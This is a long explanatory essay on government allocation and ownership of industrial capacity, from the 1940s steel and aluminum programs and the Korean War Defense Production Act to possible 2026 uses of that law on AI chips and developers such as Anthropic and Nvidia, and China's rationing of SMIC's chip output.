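Companies were reluctant to build plants because the orders might stop long before a plant had paid for itself. In the spring of 1940 Eugene Grace, the head of Bethlehem Steel, said that defense plants would have no commercial value and that he could not justify spending his stockholders' money on them. According to the Department of Commerce, the rubber and oil companies would not put their own money into synthetic rubber either.

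That summer, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation offered to lend Curtiss-Wright, an aircraft manufacturer, the whole cost of an engine plant at 3 percent interest. The company would repay the loan only out of what the Army and Navy paid for its engines, and it would keep the plant afterwards. Curtiss-Wright declined, partly because the repayments would have made a legal limit on its profits more complicated to apply.

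Clifford Durr, a lawyer at the corporation, thought the terms absurdly generous. He argued that if the government put up the money, it should own the plant and lease it to a manufacturer who knew how to run it. The government would then bear the risk that nobody needed the plant after the war, leaving the manufacturer with the risk of running it badly. Senator Robert Taft objected that a public corporation with such powers could go into almost any business, including farming, but Congress passed the law in June 1940.

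The first lease, with the Packard Motor Car Company in September 1940, covered machinery for making Rolls-Royce aircraft engines. According to White, the Defense Plant Corporation paid $8 million for the machinery and kept the title, while Britain, which was to get two thirds of the engines, contributed $16 million. Packard paid rent of $1,500 for each engine it delivered to the American government. It could add this rent to the price of the engine, but no other charge for using the machinery, so the armed services in effect paid the rent. At the planned rate of 800 engines a month, a third of them American, the rent would come to $400,000 a month and cover the $8 million in 20 months.

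Packard also had an option to buy all the machinery. The price was the original cost plus 4 percent interest a year, minus either 10 percent depreciation a year or the rent already paid, whichever left the higher price. Assuming simple interest, the price after five years under the depreciation formula would be $5.6 million.

Private companies operated most of the plants under similar leases. They ran some others on the government's behalf, including the $200 million Geneva steel works in Utah and about $700 million of synthetic rubber plants.

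The Defense Plant Corporation owned its plants and could in principle have directed how they were run, but it mostly left that to the companies that leased them. Its auditors complained after the war that it had not received current reports of what the plants produced and sold, and had not supervised the companies carefully. Its records were so poor that it could not be sure it had recovered every plant it had paid for.

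Government ownership did not guarantee a good bargain either. Alcoa had made all of the country's raw aluminum before the war, so the government needed its help to expand production. Time's *More Aluminum* reported in 1941 that the government would put up $250 million for plants that it would own and that Alcoa and two other private companies would operate. Jesse Jones, who controlled the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, negotiated Alcoa's contract himself. According to American Affairs, Alcoa would keep 15 percent of the profits from the public plants and pay the rest as rent, and the government would cover any losses. If demand fell far enough, the public plants would have to cut their output by twice as much as Alcoa's own plants. Durr objected, and a Senate report called the contract "entirely too favorable to Alcoa." The negotiations also took time, and less than a tenth of the new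 capacity was ready when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

### Buying metal and guaranteeing orders

The Metals Reserve Company, another subsidiary of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, bought and stockpiled scarce metals. By March 1942 it had committed $2.2 billion. It and its parent had contracted for a billion pounds of Canadian aluminum, to be delivered over three years.

The government also paid mines to produce more. Under a plan adopted in 1942, copper, lead and zinc mines received the ceiling price up to a quota and a higher price for anything beyond it. The premium restored some of the incentive that price control had removed, without raising the price of every ton.

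The government could increase supply without owning the new tools or plants. Machine-tool makers were afraid to expand, so the Defense Plant Corporation ordered tools from them in advance and canceled each order when a manufacturer bought the tool. Henderson puts these orders at about $1.9 billion and says the corporation had to buy very few of the tools itself. Companies could also write off the cost of approved defense plants against tax over five years. This tax treatment applied to about $6.5 billion of facilities, roughly a quarter of manufacturing investment.

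But money did not remove the need for allocation. By March 1942 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation had authorized a loan of up to $56 million for an oil pipeline from Texas and Louisiana to the East Coast. Construction had not begun because there was no steel for it.

### A shipyard that performed badly

In December 1943 Roosevelt authorized the Navy to take over the Los Angeles Shipbuilding and Drydock Corporation's yard because the company had failed to perform its Navy contracts satisfactorily, according to the executive order in the Federal Register (1943).

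Allotments offered no good remedy for this. The Board could have cut off the yard's steel, but then the yard would have finished even fewer ships. The Navy wanted better management, so it needed the power to run the yard. The order let the Navy take possession of the yard and operate it without buying the company. A president's power to do this is limited, as the Supreme Court showed in 1952 when it stopped the seizure of the steel mills.

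### Selling the plants

Because the government owned the plants, it was left with the surplus. About half of the country's aluminum ingot capacity closed in 1944, and the Board's policy was to make the cuts in government plants until private ones could return to civilian production.

The government did not intend to keep most of its factories, but selling them took years. The Defense Plant Corporation's program had $6.8 billion invested in plants and machinery in June 1945. By September 1947 the government had sold property valued at about $2.1 billion, according to White's figures, but kept a right to take back $350 million of it.

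The government found some buyers easily. Bethlehem Steel paid $22 million, the full construction cost, for coke ovens, blast furnaces and other equipment that the government had built on Bethlehem's sites, though *Time* noted that many people thought some war plants were worth only a quarter of their cost. U.S. Steel at first declined to take over Geneva, which it had built for the government. According to *Time*, one reason was that the law limited leases on large metals plants to five years and did not allow an option to buy.

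The government used its aluminum plants to create competitors for Alcoa. It leased two in Arkansas to Reynolds Metals and two near Spokane to Henry Kaiser's companies. The Spokane plants had cost about $70 million, and their rent would rise from $458,000 in the first year to $3.9 million in the fifth, according to *Time*. Stuart Symington, who was in charge of surplus property, had asked Congress for a subsidy under which operators would get 15 percent of the profits and the government would bear most of the losses. Jones had given Alcoa much the same terms in 1941, though *Time* presented the subsidy as a way to break monopolies. Symington could not have used Alcoa's wartime allotments in this way, because they left the government with nothing to lease or sell.

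### Control "without ownership"

The Controlled Materials Plan left most firms in private hands, but the government paid for much of the increase in the supply that the plan divided, and it often owned the plants it paid for. This was clearest in aluminum, which stopped being scarce partly because the government had paid for so many smelters. In steel, where most of the mills already existed, dividing the output well mattered more.

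Government money probably mattered more than government ownership of the plants. Tax relief, advance orders and premium prices all increased supply while leaving the assets in private hands. Government ownership was most useful where a company would not accept the risk of owning a plant, or where the government was paying the whole cost and did not want to give the plant away. A government that allotted AI chips today would copy only the part of the wartime system that shared out what the factories could make. If it also wanted more chips, it would have to fund them separately.

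## The Defense Production Act, from Korean War steel to AI companies

After 1945 Congress let most of the wartime power to ration metal lapse. In September 1950, less than three months after North Korea invaded the South, *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) gave the president that power again, in much the same words as in 1942. Part of the law is still in force, and in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against an AI company.

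### Rationing for a partial mobilization

President Harry Truman gave the job to a new National Production Authority in the Commerce Department. It began with priority ratings, as Washington had in 1940, but used a single rating, DO, to avoid having multiple grades again. A defense order ranked above every unrated order and equal to every other defense order. But officials soon extended the ratings to work that only supported the defense program. In February 1951 they let any business use the DO-97 rating to buy supplies for maintenance and repair. DO ratings therefore had the same weakness as the A-1 ratings of ten years earlier.

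The second Controlled Materials Plan took effect on July 1, 1951. Charles Wilson, who had taken over Eberstadt's job in 1943, now directed the whole mobilization. Officials kept the old procedures almost unchanged. Agencies still submitted quarterly claims, and makers of standard parts still applied separately, now to the National Production Authority.

The main difference was the size of the civilian economy. Defense took about 14 percent of national output at the peak of the Korean War, compared with about 40 percent in the Second World War, and factories kept making cars and refrigerators throughout. For the plan's first three months, makers of consumer durables stayed outside it and bought the metal that defense programs had left, up to a percentage of what they had used in the first half of 1950. From October 1951 they needed allotments too, so officials in effect limited how many cars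 Americans could buy when they set the car companies' shares of steel and copper.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the Korean War controls as rationing between military and civilian production, whereas the Second World War plan had mostly divided metal among war programs. The Korean War controls were also harder to justify to manufacturers. In 1943, a refrigerator maker could see that the country was fighting for its survival, but in 1951 he was giving up copper for a limited war and a military buildup that might go on for years.

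The plan ended on June 30, 1953, as supplies improved and the fighting in Korea neared its end. The Defense Materials System replaced it the next day. Contractors for the armed forces and the atomic energy program still received allotments, and the mills had to reserve part of their output for these contractors, but everyone else could buy metal freely. In 1984 the Commerce Department merged this system and the rules on ratings into the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the regulation that applies today.

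Congress narrowed the law in the month the plan ended. The original act had seven titles, and Congress let four expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group. The four covered requisitioning property, controlling prices and wages, settling labor disputes and controlling credit. Congress left the power to allocate in place but restricted its use in civilian markets.

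### Truman seizes the steel mills

While the second plan was running, Truman tried to take over the companies whose steel it allocated. The steelworkers' union wanted higher wages, and the companies refused unless they could raise prices by more than the government's price controllers would allow. Wilson resigned over the dispute in March 1952. On April 8, hours before a strike was due to begin, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the United States.

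An allotment could not have solved Truman's problem, because it divides the steel that mills produce and gives nobody the power to make them produce it. The act let the president direct a mill to fill Army orders first, but it excluded employment contracts from this priority power, so he could not direct steelworkers to come to work. Truman therefore wanted an owner's power to settle with the workforce and keep the plant open.

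The companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, decided on June 2, 1952, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself." No statute authorized the seizure. Congress had considered letting the government seize plants in labor disputes when it wrote the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, but decided against it. The Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property, but the government had not followed the act's procedures, which its lawyers called too cumbersome for the crisis. The Court also held that Truman's role as commander in chief did not allow him to take over factories at home to keep a labor dispute from stopping production.

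The Court ruled against the seizure of the steel mills because Truman had ordered it without authorization from Congress. Black wrote that Congress could authorize the taking of private property for public use.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which later courts have relied on more than Black's, explains why allocation survived. Jackson argued that a president has the most power when he acts with the authorization of Congress, less when Congress has been silent, and least when he acts against its expressed or implied will. He put the seizure in the last category, but the Controlled Materials Plan fell in the first because Congress had authorized allocation in the act. Nobody in the case had challenged the plan. The Court had also upheld wartime allocation in 1944, when it let officials cut off a Washington fuel dealer, L. P. Steuart & Bro., for breaking the rationing rules.

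After the ruling, the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days. The plan continued through the strike, but most of the mills were closed, so there was little new steel to allocate.

Congress let the act's requisition title expire a year later and formally repealed it in 2009. One seizure power remains, in section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948. It lets the president place a compulsory order for the armed forces with a manufacturer and, if the owner refuses to fill it, take possession of the plant in return for fair compensation. Truman's lawyers had not relied on this law either. It would not obviously help a president who wanted general control of an AI developer, because it applies only when the company refuses a particular military order.

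### Rated orders today

Title I of the act contains the powers over orders and supplies. The president can require that a defense contract take priority over any other contract, and can require any company he finds capable of the work to accept it. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities." The regulation turns these sentences into five instruments:

| Instrument | Effect on the company that receives it |
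|---|---|
| DO rated order | It must fill the order before unrated ones if it could not otherwise deliver on time |
| DX rated order | It must put the order ahead of DO orders as well |
| Set-aside | It must reserve supplies or capacity for rated orders that are expected later |
| Directive | It must do, or stop doing, whatever officials specify |
| Allotment | It may use no more than a stated quantity for a stated purpose |

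The Defense Department places hundreds of thousands of rated orders a year, nearly all of them DO. Only the secretary of defense or his deputy can approve a program for DX ratings, which keeps DX ratings rare, just as the bomb project's liaison officer kept AAA ratings rare in 1944. A supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, and it must pass the rating on to its own suppliers.

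Rozenshtein notes that a company can refuse a rated order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms or if the order is for something it does not supply. The regulation also lets a company refuse to sell an item that it makes or acquires only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. The Commerce Department can override any of these exceptions.

The maximum penalties for a willful violation of Title I are the same as in 1942. After eight decades of inflation, the $10,000 fine would be negligible for a large technology company. The prison term is a more serious threat to its executives, and the government can also ask a court for an injunction.

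Section 707 of the act protects companies from claims for damages that result from obeying an order, much as the 1942 law did. A cloud company that broke a commercial contract to fill a DX order would have a defense if the customer sued. But the government does not promise to cover the company's losses if that defense fails. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the act did not oblige the government to reimburse companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under rated contracts and later settled with veterans who sued them.

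Section 707 also forbids a company to charge more for a rated order than for comparable ones. Officials cannot set the price themselves, because another section bars wage and price controls unless Congress first approves them by joint resolution. Rationing under today's act would therefore lack the price ceilings of 1943. If chips ran short, their price could rise even for firms with an allotment, and who used them would still depend partly on what firms could pay.

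### Rationing the civilian market

The regulation still provides for allotments, so officials could ration chips without creating a new mechanism, but allotments are harder to use than ratings. The Commerce Department's policy is to allocate only when ratings cannot meet defense needs or would cause a severe and prolonged disruption. The department must also prepare a plan describing the shortage, the aim of the allocation and the expected effect on civilian buyers.

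In 1953 Congress added the condition that the president cannot use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. He must also find that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting normal distribution enough to cause "appreciable hardship." The statute requires these findings only for that kind of control, so an ordinary DO order does not need them, although the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes them as a requirement for any use of Title I.

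A president who wanted to ration AI chips across the economy would probably find it easy to call them scarce and essential. The other finding would be harder to make, because it suits a shortage in which the armed forces need so much of a material that filling their orders would severely disrupt the civilian market. If the Pentagon wanted 5 percent of the available chips, it could get them with rated orders and leave the rest of the market alone. If a president capped the computing power that private developers use because he thought their models were becoming dangerous, he would be restricting use rather than obtaining supplies. His lawyers could argue that the cap promotes national defense, which the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, but they would still have to connect the cap to a defense need for chips.

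### Are chips and computing time covered?

AI chips easily count as materials, because the act's definition includes components, products and "items of supply" as well as raw materials. A data center counts as a facility, a term that covers almost any building except farms, churches and private homes, along with services connected with using the building.

Time on someone else's chips is most naturally a service. The definition of services covers any effort needed to develop, produce or use an industrial resource or a critical technology item, and Rozenshtein notes that the government already uses ratings to buy software and information technology services. A 2012 executive order gave the Commerce Department authority over all materials, services and facilities not assigned to another department, including chips and computing. In September 2026, President Donald Trump changed the order's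 energy provisions to let the Interior and Energy departments each use the act's energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

Whether cloud computing is labeled a service or a material could affect the legal conditions for rationing it. The act's limit on controlling the civilian market mentions only a "material," so the government could argue that it may ration cloud computing, as a service, without making the findings it would need for chips. A cloud company could reply that the act defines materials to include services ancillary to their use, and that renting out a chip is such a service. No court seems to have decided the point.

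Google could not claim the exception for goods that a company keeps for its own use, because it rents out time on its own chips. A developer that had built a cluster for itself and never rented it out probably could, at least until the Commerce Department overrode the exception. A company has less room to refuse an allotment, because it must accept an allocation order even when it could have rejected a rated order.

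Suppose a developer controls 100,000 chips and rents some of them to customers. A DO order for 10,000 chips would give the government the use of them and leave the developer free to use the other 90,000 as it liked. An allotment of 40,000 chips for training new models would limit the developer's own work, even if the government used no chips itself. Only the allotment resembles what the Controlled Materials Plan did with steel, and the government has very little recent experience with allotments. James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has found that the allocation power was hardly used after the Korean War. The main exception was during the coronavirus pandemic, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency allocated scarce medical supplies and, for a time, kept masks and gloves from leaving the country. The agency later said it might not have had enough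 trained staff to manage its use of the act.

### The threat against Anthropic

The federal government first used the act on AI developers in 2023, when President Joe Biden ordered them to report on their training of large models, their safety tests and their protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He relied on Title VII, which lets the government collect information from companies. Republicans called this use of the act overreach, and Trump rescinded the order when he returned to office.

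In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to go much further. The Defense Department had agreed in its contract with Anthropic not to use the company's Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all of the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

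Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, analyzed the threat the next day. Hegseth had probably meant Title I, and Rozenshtein thought an order's legality depended on what it would demand. An order to serve the Pentagon first would have rested on well-established authority, but the Pentagon was not facing delays and wanted to change what it was allowed to do with the product.

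One possible demand was for the same Claude without the contract's restrictions. The government could argue that the model would stay the same and only the terms of sale would change. It could also point to the power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Anthropic could argue that the restrictions are part of the service, and that an unrestricted Claude is a product it does not sell. Baker thinks Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted to make companies supply products they do not ordinarily sell, though some government agencies read the act more broadly. Rozenshtein considers the question open but thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favors the government.

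The Pentagon could also have ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its built-in restraints. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government's best argument would be that the act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item. But the Supreme Court has become skeptical of officials who claim very large powers under ambiguous laws, and had recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs partly on this ground. An order to retrain might also violate the First Amendment, if a developer's choices about how its model responds count as protected expression. Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests, but the FBI relied on a general procedural law, while the Defense Production Act at least explicitly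 lets the president compel production.

In the terms used for 1942 (customer, allocator and owner), Hegseth was trying to use an allocator's law to get something an owner could have ordered. Anthropic's owners could drop a restriction or retrain a model at any time. The act might have covered an order to change the contract terms, but probably not one to retrain a model, and either order would have been challenged in court immediately.

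The deadline passed, and no order under the act became public. Instead, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in defense work. This is closer to a customer's power, since it limits what the government and its contractors will buy. Rozenshtein had pointed out that the government could not easily argue both that the technology is too risky for the military to depend on and that it is so essential that the government must compel access to it. A divided federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. A California court had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation, according to a November review by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

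Rozenshtein also argued that Hegseth did not have to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior. That may be true in general, and other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. But Anthropic kept its restrictions and fought the designation in court.

### Nvidia and its chief executive

In November 2026 the *Washington Post*, citing three people familiar with the discussions, reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the act to pressure the board of Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned, and the administration wanted him back because it feared that losing him would hurt the United States in its technology race with China. The board reinstated him on November 23, 11 days after he left. The Pentagon denied the report. *Pentagon denies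 Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026) quotes an official as saying that the conversations "never happened." But Trump said openly that he had been in touch with the board and "convinced them" to bring Huang back.

Even if the discussions took place, they produced no order, and it is hard to see how one could lawfully have reinstated Huang. The act does not let a president make personnel changes at a private company, as The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* points out. An unnamed official told the *Post* that the act could instead "force Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects," which would reduce the company's profits.

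The size of that threat depends on which power the official had in mind. The government has to pay Nvidia's regular price under a rated order, so the company would lose money mainly by making its commercial customers wait. The armed forces probably could not use enough chips for this to hurt Nvidia much. Reserving a large part of Nvidia's output would hurt far more, but the government would need to use the allocation power and have a defense program that could justify it. The threat is also limited in practice because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, where a rated order has no legal force.

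The official's idea was to use control over Nvidia's production to influence who ran the company. A board may give in to such pressure even when a court would not enforce it. The government would then have some of an owner's influence without paying for the company or facing the legal limits on an actual order.

### In force until December 11

In early December 2026 the act is in force, but most of it expires on December 11. Congress has always given it an expiry date and has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950. The defense policy law of December 2025 extended it from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). On September 1 Congress passed a stopgap spending law that extended the act, along with federal government funding, to December 11. The Senate approved the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to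 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and the president signed it on September 2.

By the end of November, Congress had not extended the act again, and lawmakers expected another stopgap funding bill lasting into February or March, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that on December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began preparing to pass a stopgap and the annual defense policy bill as one package. Either bill would be a natural place to extend the act again, since Congress has used both kinds of bill to do so within the past year.

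Congress has let the act lapse before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. The 1990–91 lapse covered the whole of the Gulf War, but the government kept rating military orders under other laws, including section 18 of the Selective Service Act. A lapse this December would disrupt a ration of AI chips more than ordinary military purchasing, because those other laws give priority to military orders but provide no general power to allocate. A few provisions never expire, including the protection from liability, the ban on price controls and a separate power over supplies for energy production.

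### Subsidies, emergencies and a stalled bill

Much of the criticism of the act concerns money. Title III lets the government lend, subsidize and buy to expand production, as the Reconstruction Finance Corporation did in the 1940s. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense to turn a tool for wartime mobilization into a general means of subsidizing favored industries.

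Recent uses of the act give him examples. In October 2026, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries. The administration said the money would lower fuel prices, though experts were skeptical, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. Two weeks later, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described support for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Some members of Congress had objected in the same way when Biden used the act for clean energy. For 2027, the Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion under the act, more than twice the $13.1 billion that the Congressional Research Service counts in appropriations since 2020.

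The act's defenders see it as one of the few ways to build up an industrial base that private investors have neglected. Some members of Congress urged Trump to use it sooner in the pandemic, when hospitals were short of supplies. The Conference Board's *reauthorization of defense production act* also notes bipartisan support for some uses in domestic production. This is a reasonable defense of loans for munitions plants, but it has little bearing on whether a defense secretary should use the act to rewrite an AI company's contract. Rozenshtein objects to that use for a different reason than Grabow does. He thinks Congress should decide what the military may do with AI, and that a Korean War production law is a poor substitute for its decision.

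The government has also used money under the act to buy shares in companies. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earth metals, and the deal positioned it to become the company's largest shareholder. The act does not explicitly authorize such investments. A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would forbid investments that left the government owning 15 percent or more of a company. It would also require officials to sell the government's shares as soon as commercially feasible. If the bill passed, the government could not use the act to nationalize an AI developer by buying its stock.

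The bill would extend the act to September 2031 and also restrict Title I. The president could use the power over priorities only for a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This might have made the threat against Anthropic harder to carry out, since Hegseth would have needed to tie it to an emergency. A determined president could meet that requirement fairly easily, because presidents have declared dozens of national emergencies since the 1970s and many are still in effect. The change could cause more trouble for the DO orders that the Pentagon places every day, unless officials tied those to an existing emergency too.

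The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching one. In June, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Palmer, 2026) proposed changing only the act's expiry date, to 2031. If Congress does not pass the reform bill before a new House takes office on January 3, 2027, the bill's supporters will have to start again.

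## Chips and cluster time that governments already allocate

Governments already decide who gets some of the world's chips and computing time, although no U.S. president has used the Defense Production Act to ration AI chips. Chinese officials steer the output of the country's largest contract chipmaker, American science agencies award hours on public supercomputers, and the Commerce Department limits sales of AI chips abroad. Only some of this resembles how the Requirements Committee allocated steel in 1943.

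### SMIC's wafers and Huawei

Most companies that design AI chips have them made by a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. Nvidia uses TSMC in Taiwan. American restrictions have largely stopped Chinese designers from having their best chips made abroad, so they turn to a Chinese foundry, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). Every Chinese AI chip company depends on SMIC's capacity, according to *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, a comment from MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

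In the Wall Street Journal article *America's semiconductor restrictions are biting in China*, Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan (2025) reported that the shortage had become so acute that the government had begun intervening in how SMIC's output was distributed, trying to put Huawei's needs first. A few months later, Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* cited two people who said that central and local governments had helped decide how much capacity each chip designer got. Huawei still had the most support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head, Sugon, and smaller firms such as Moore Threads and MetaX.

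The two accounts describe somewhat different powers. Putting Huawei first is like giving it a priority rating, while deciding how much capacity each designer gets is closer to an allotment. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and neither gives a figure for any company's share or identifies the office that sets it. It is also unknown how long a share lasts, whether a firm can appeal, and what happens to capacity it does not use.

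SMIC has given an ordinary commercial explanation for how it allocates capacity. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November 2026 that the company had adjusted its allocation because demand from Chinese customers was growing faster than overall demand (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, in the state-run *Global Times*). But Zhao was talking about the company's whole business, which includes many simpler chips, so his remark is weak evidence about the advanced production lines.

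Foundries measure capacity in wafers, the discs of silicon from which they cut chips. Rationing wafers is less exact than rationing steel by the ton, because the number of working chips depends on the design and on the yield, the proportion of chips without serious defects. If each wafer has room for 60 chips, 1,000 wafers give 30,000 working chips at a yield of 50 percent, but 12,000 at 20 percent. The market research firm TrendForce put yields on SMIC's newest processes at around 20 percent in *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025). An official who allotted wafers would have to allow for this waste, as the wartime bills of materials did.

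The Chinese state also owns part of SMIC (Fortune, 2024), so this is an imperfect example of allocation without ownership. When an official tells SMIC to serve Huawei first, its managers may be obeying a regulator, a shareholder or both. However, the state's shareholdings do not explain the ranking of customers. Cambricon, which is partly state-owned, ranks behind Huawei, which says its employees own it.

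Officials have also told chipmakers what to make. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, used to specialize in older types of chip. According to Nikkei Asia's sources, it joined the effort to make advanced ones as central and local governments demanded more domestic production. An owner would usually make that kind of decision, which goes beyond dividing up existing output.

### Who went without

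Chinese policy increased demand for SMIC's chips while officials were rationing them. In September 2025 the government told technology firms to stop ordering a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Faces AI Chip Shortage Amid U.S. Restrictions* (2025). In November it reportedly ordered new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. The War Production Board had stopped car production to free metal for weapons, whereas Beijing turned away a substitute for the chips it was short of. It may have accepted a worse shortage to guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market. Wendy Chang, an analyst at MERICS, calls the policy a "giant bet" that domestic technology can compete and that AI development will not suffer.

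Huawei's rivals have had trouble expanding. At the end of 2025, Cambricon reportedly wanted to more than triple its output to about 500,000 AI chips in 2026. TrendForce doubted that it could, because at least seven designers, including Huawei, were competing for the same SMIC process. MetaX instead linked several smaller, older chips, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch*. Such systems use a lot of electricity, and local governments have subsidized the power bills of large technology companies.

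It is harder to say how much of this the officials caused. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, delayed a model in 2025 because it lacked chips, according to Wei and colleagues. But there were too few chips to go around however officials divided them, so their preference for Huawei affected only who went short.

By July 2026, fifteen chip designers were still competing for SMIC's 7-nanometer capacity, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026), which describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. In August, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that buyers had taken all the available supply of one of Huawei's main AI chips. SMIC, running at about 94 percent of capacity, raised its prices that month, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer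 prices* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Chip capacity in China is therefore rationed partly by price, which the wartime ceiling of 12 cents a pound prevented for American copper.

New factories may reduce Huawei's share of SMIC's production capacity. In August 2025, TrendForce (2025) summarized a *Financial Times* report that one plant dedicated to Huawei's chips would start production by the end of that year and two more in 2026. These plants and an expansion at SMIC were expected to give smaller chip designers a larger share of SMIC's capacity. Hua Hong has also begun 7-nanometer production, but Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* gives a target of only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

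### Wafers without memory

Outsiders disagree about how many advanced wafers China has to allocate. Nikkei Asia's sources put its output at under 20,000, presumably a month, with a target of 100,000 within one or two years. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, which it called a conservative estimate, and thought Huawei needed at most 20,000 of them. Huawei could therefore use everything China makes if the lower supply figure is right, but it would need at most a third of SMIC's 2026 capacity if SemiAnalysis is right, and SMIC could serve it first and still have plenty for others.

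Even a large share of wafers may not give Huawei many more good chips. An AI chip needs fast memory as well as a processor, and Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing power, considers memory the main limit on Huawei's production. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Half of them use a slower type of memory, and about 430,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by 2025. Chinese factories can supply enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 chips of Huawei's top model.

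American shipyards had the same problem when they had enough steel but too few valves. If officials gave Huawei more wafers than it could match with memory, some processors would sit unfinished while Cambricon waited for capacity. It is not known whether this has happened, but rationing wafers alone would not prevent it.

Rationing has not made up for China's small supply of chips. Epoch puts Huawei's 2026 production at 880,000 H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power based on Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Beijing can choose which Chinese company has the smallest shortage, but dividing SMIC's capacity better could not close a gap of that size.

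### Hours on public supercomputers

The US Department of Energy allocates computing time much more openly. Its INCITE program (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) awards up to 60 percent of the time on the department's largest open-science machines, Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne near Chicago. Researchers from universities, companies and government laboratories can apply. They pay nothing if they publish their results, but a company that wants to keep its results secret pays for the time.

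The unit is the node-hour, which is one of the machine's computers running for one hour. A Frontier node has four graphics processors and an Aurora node has six, so a node-hour provides four chip-hours on Frontier and six on Aurora. The two machines also use different chip models. An award of 500,000 node-hours on Frontier provides 2 million chip-hours, enough to run about 228 processors continuously for a year.

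An application has to pass two reviews. Outside scientists judge the importance of the research, and specialists at the computing centers check whether the applicant's software can use so large a machine effectively. The second review resembles the Board's checks on bills of materials, since it tests whether the applicant could use the quantity requested. Together, applicants regularly request more time than the program has, so reviewers turn down some good projects and managers cut the hours of others.

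Awards run for a year at a time, though a project can win approval for several years. The centers track each project's use and can take back hours from one that has fallen far behind. They have to act early because unused computing time is lost, whereas a shipyard that did not use its steel in March still had it in April.

The National AI Research Resource serves a wider group of users. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024 to give American researchers and teachers access to computing, data and AI models, which federal agencies and private companies contribute. Applicants describe their project and the computing they need, and reviewers match successful applicants with a supplier. Awards are not measured in a common unit, because some are hours on a university or government machine and others are credits to spend with a cloud company. Companies volunteer their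 computing time, so the government can distribute it without having any power to demand it.

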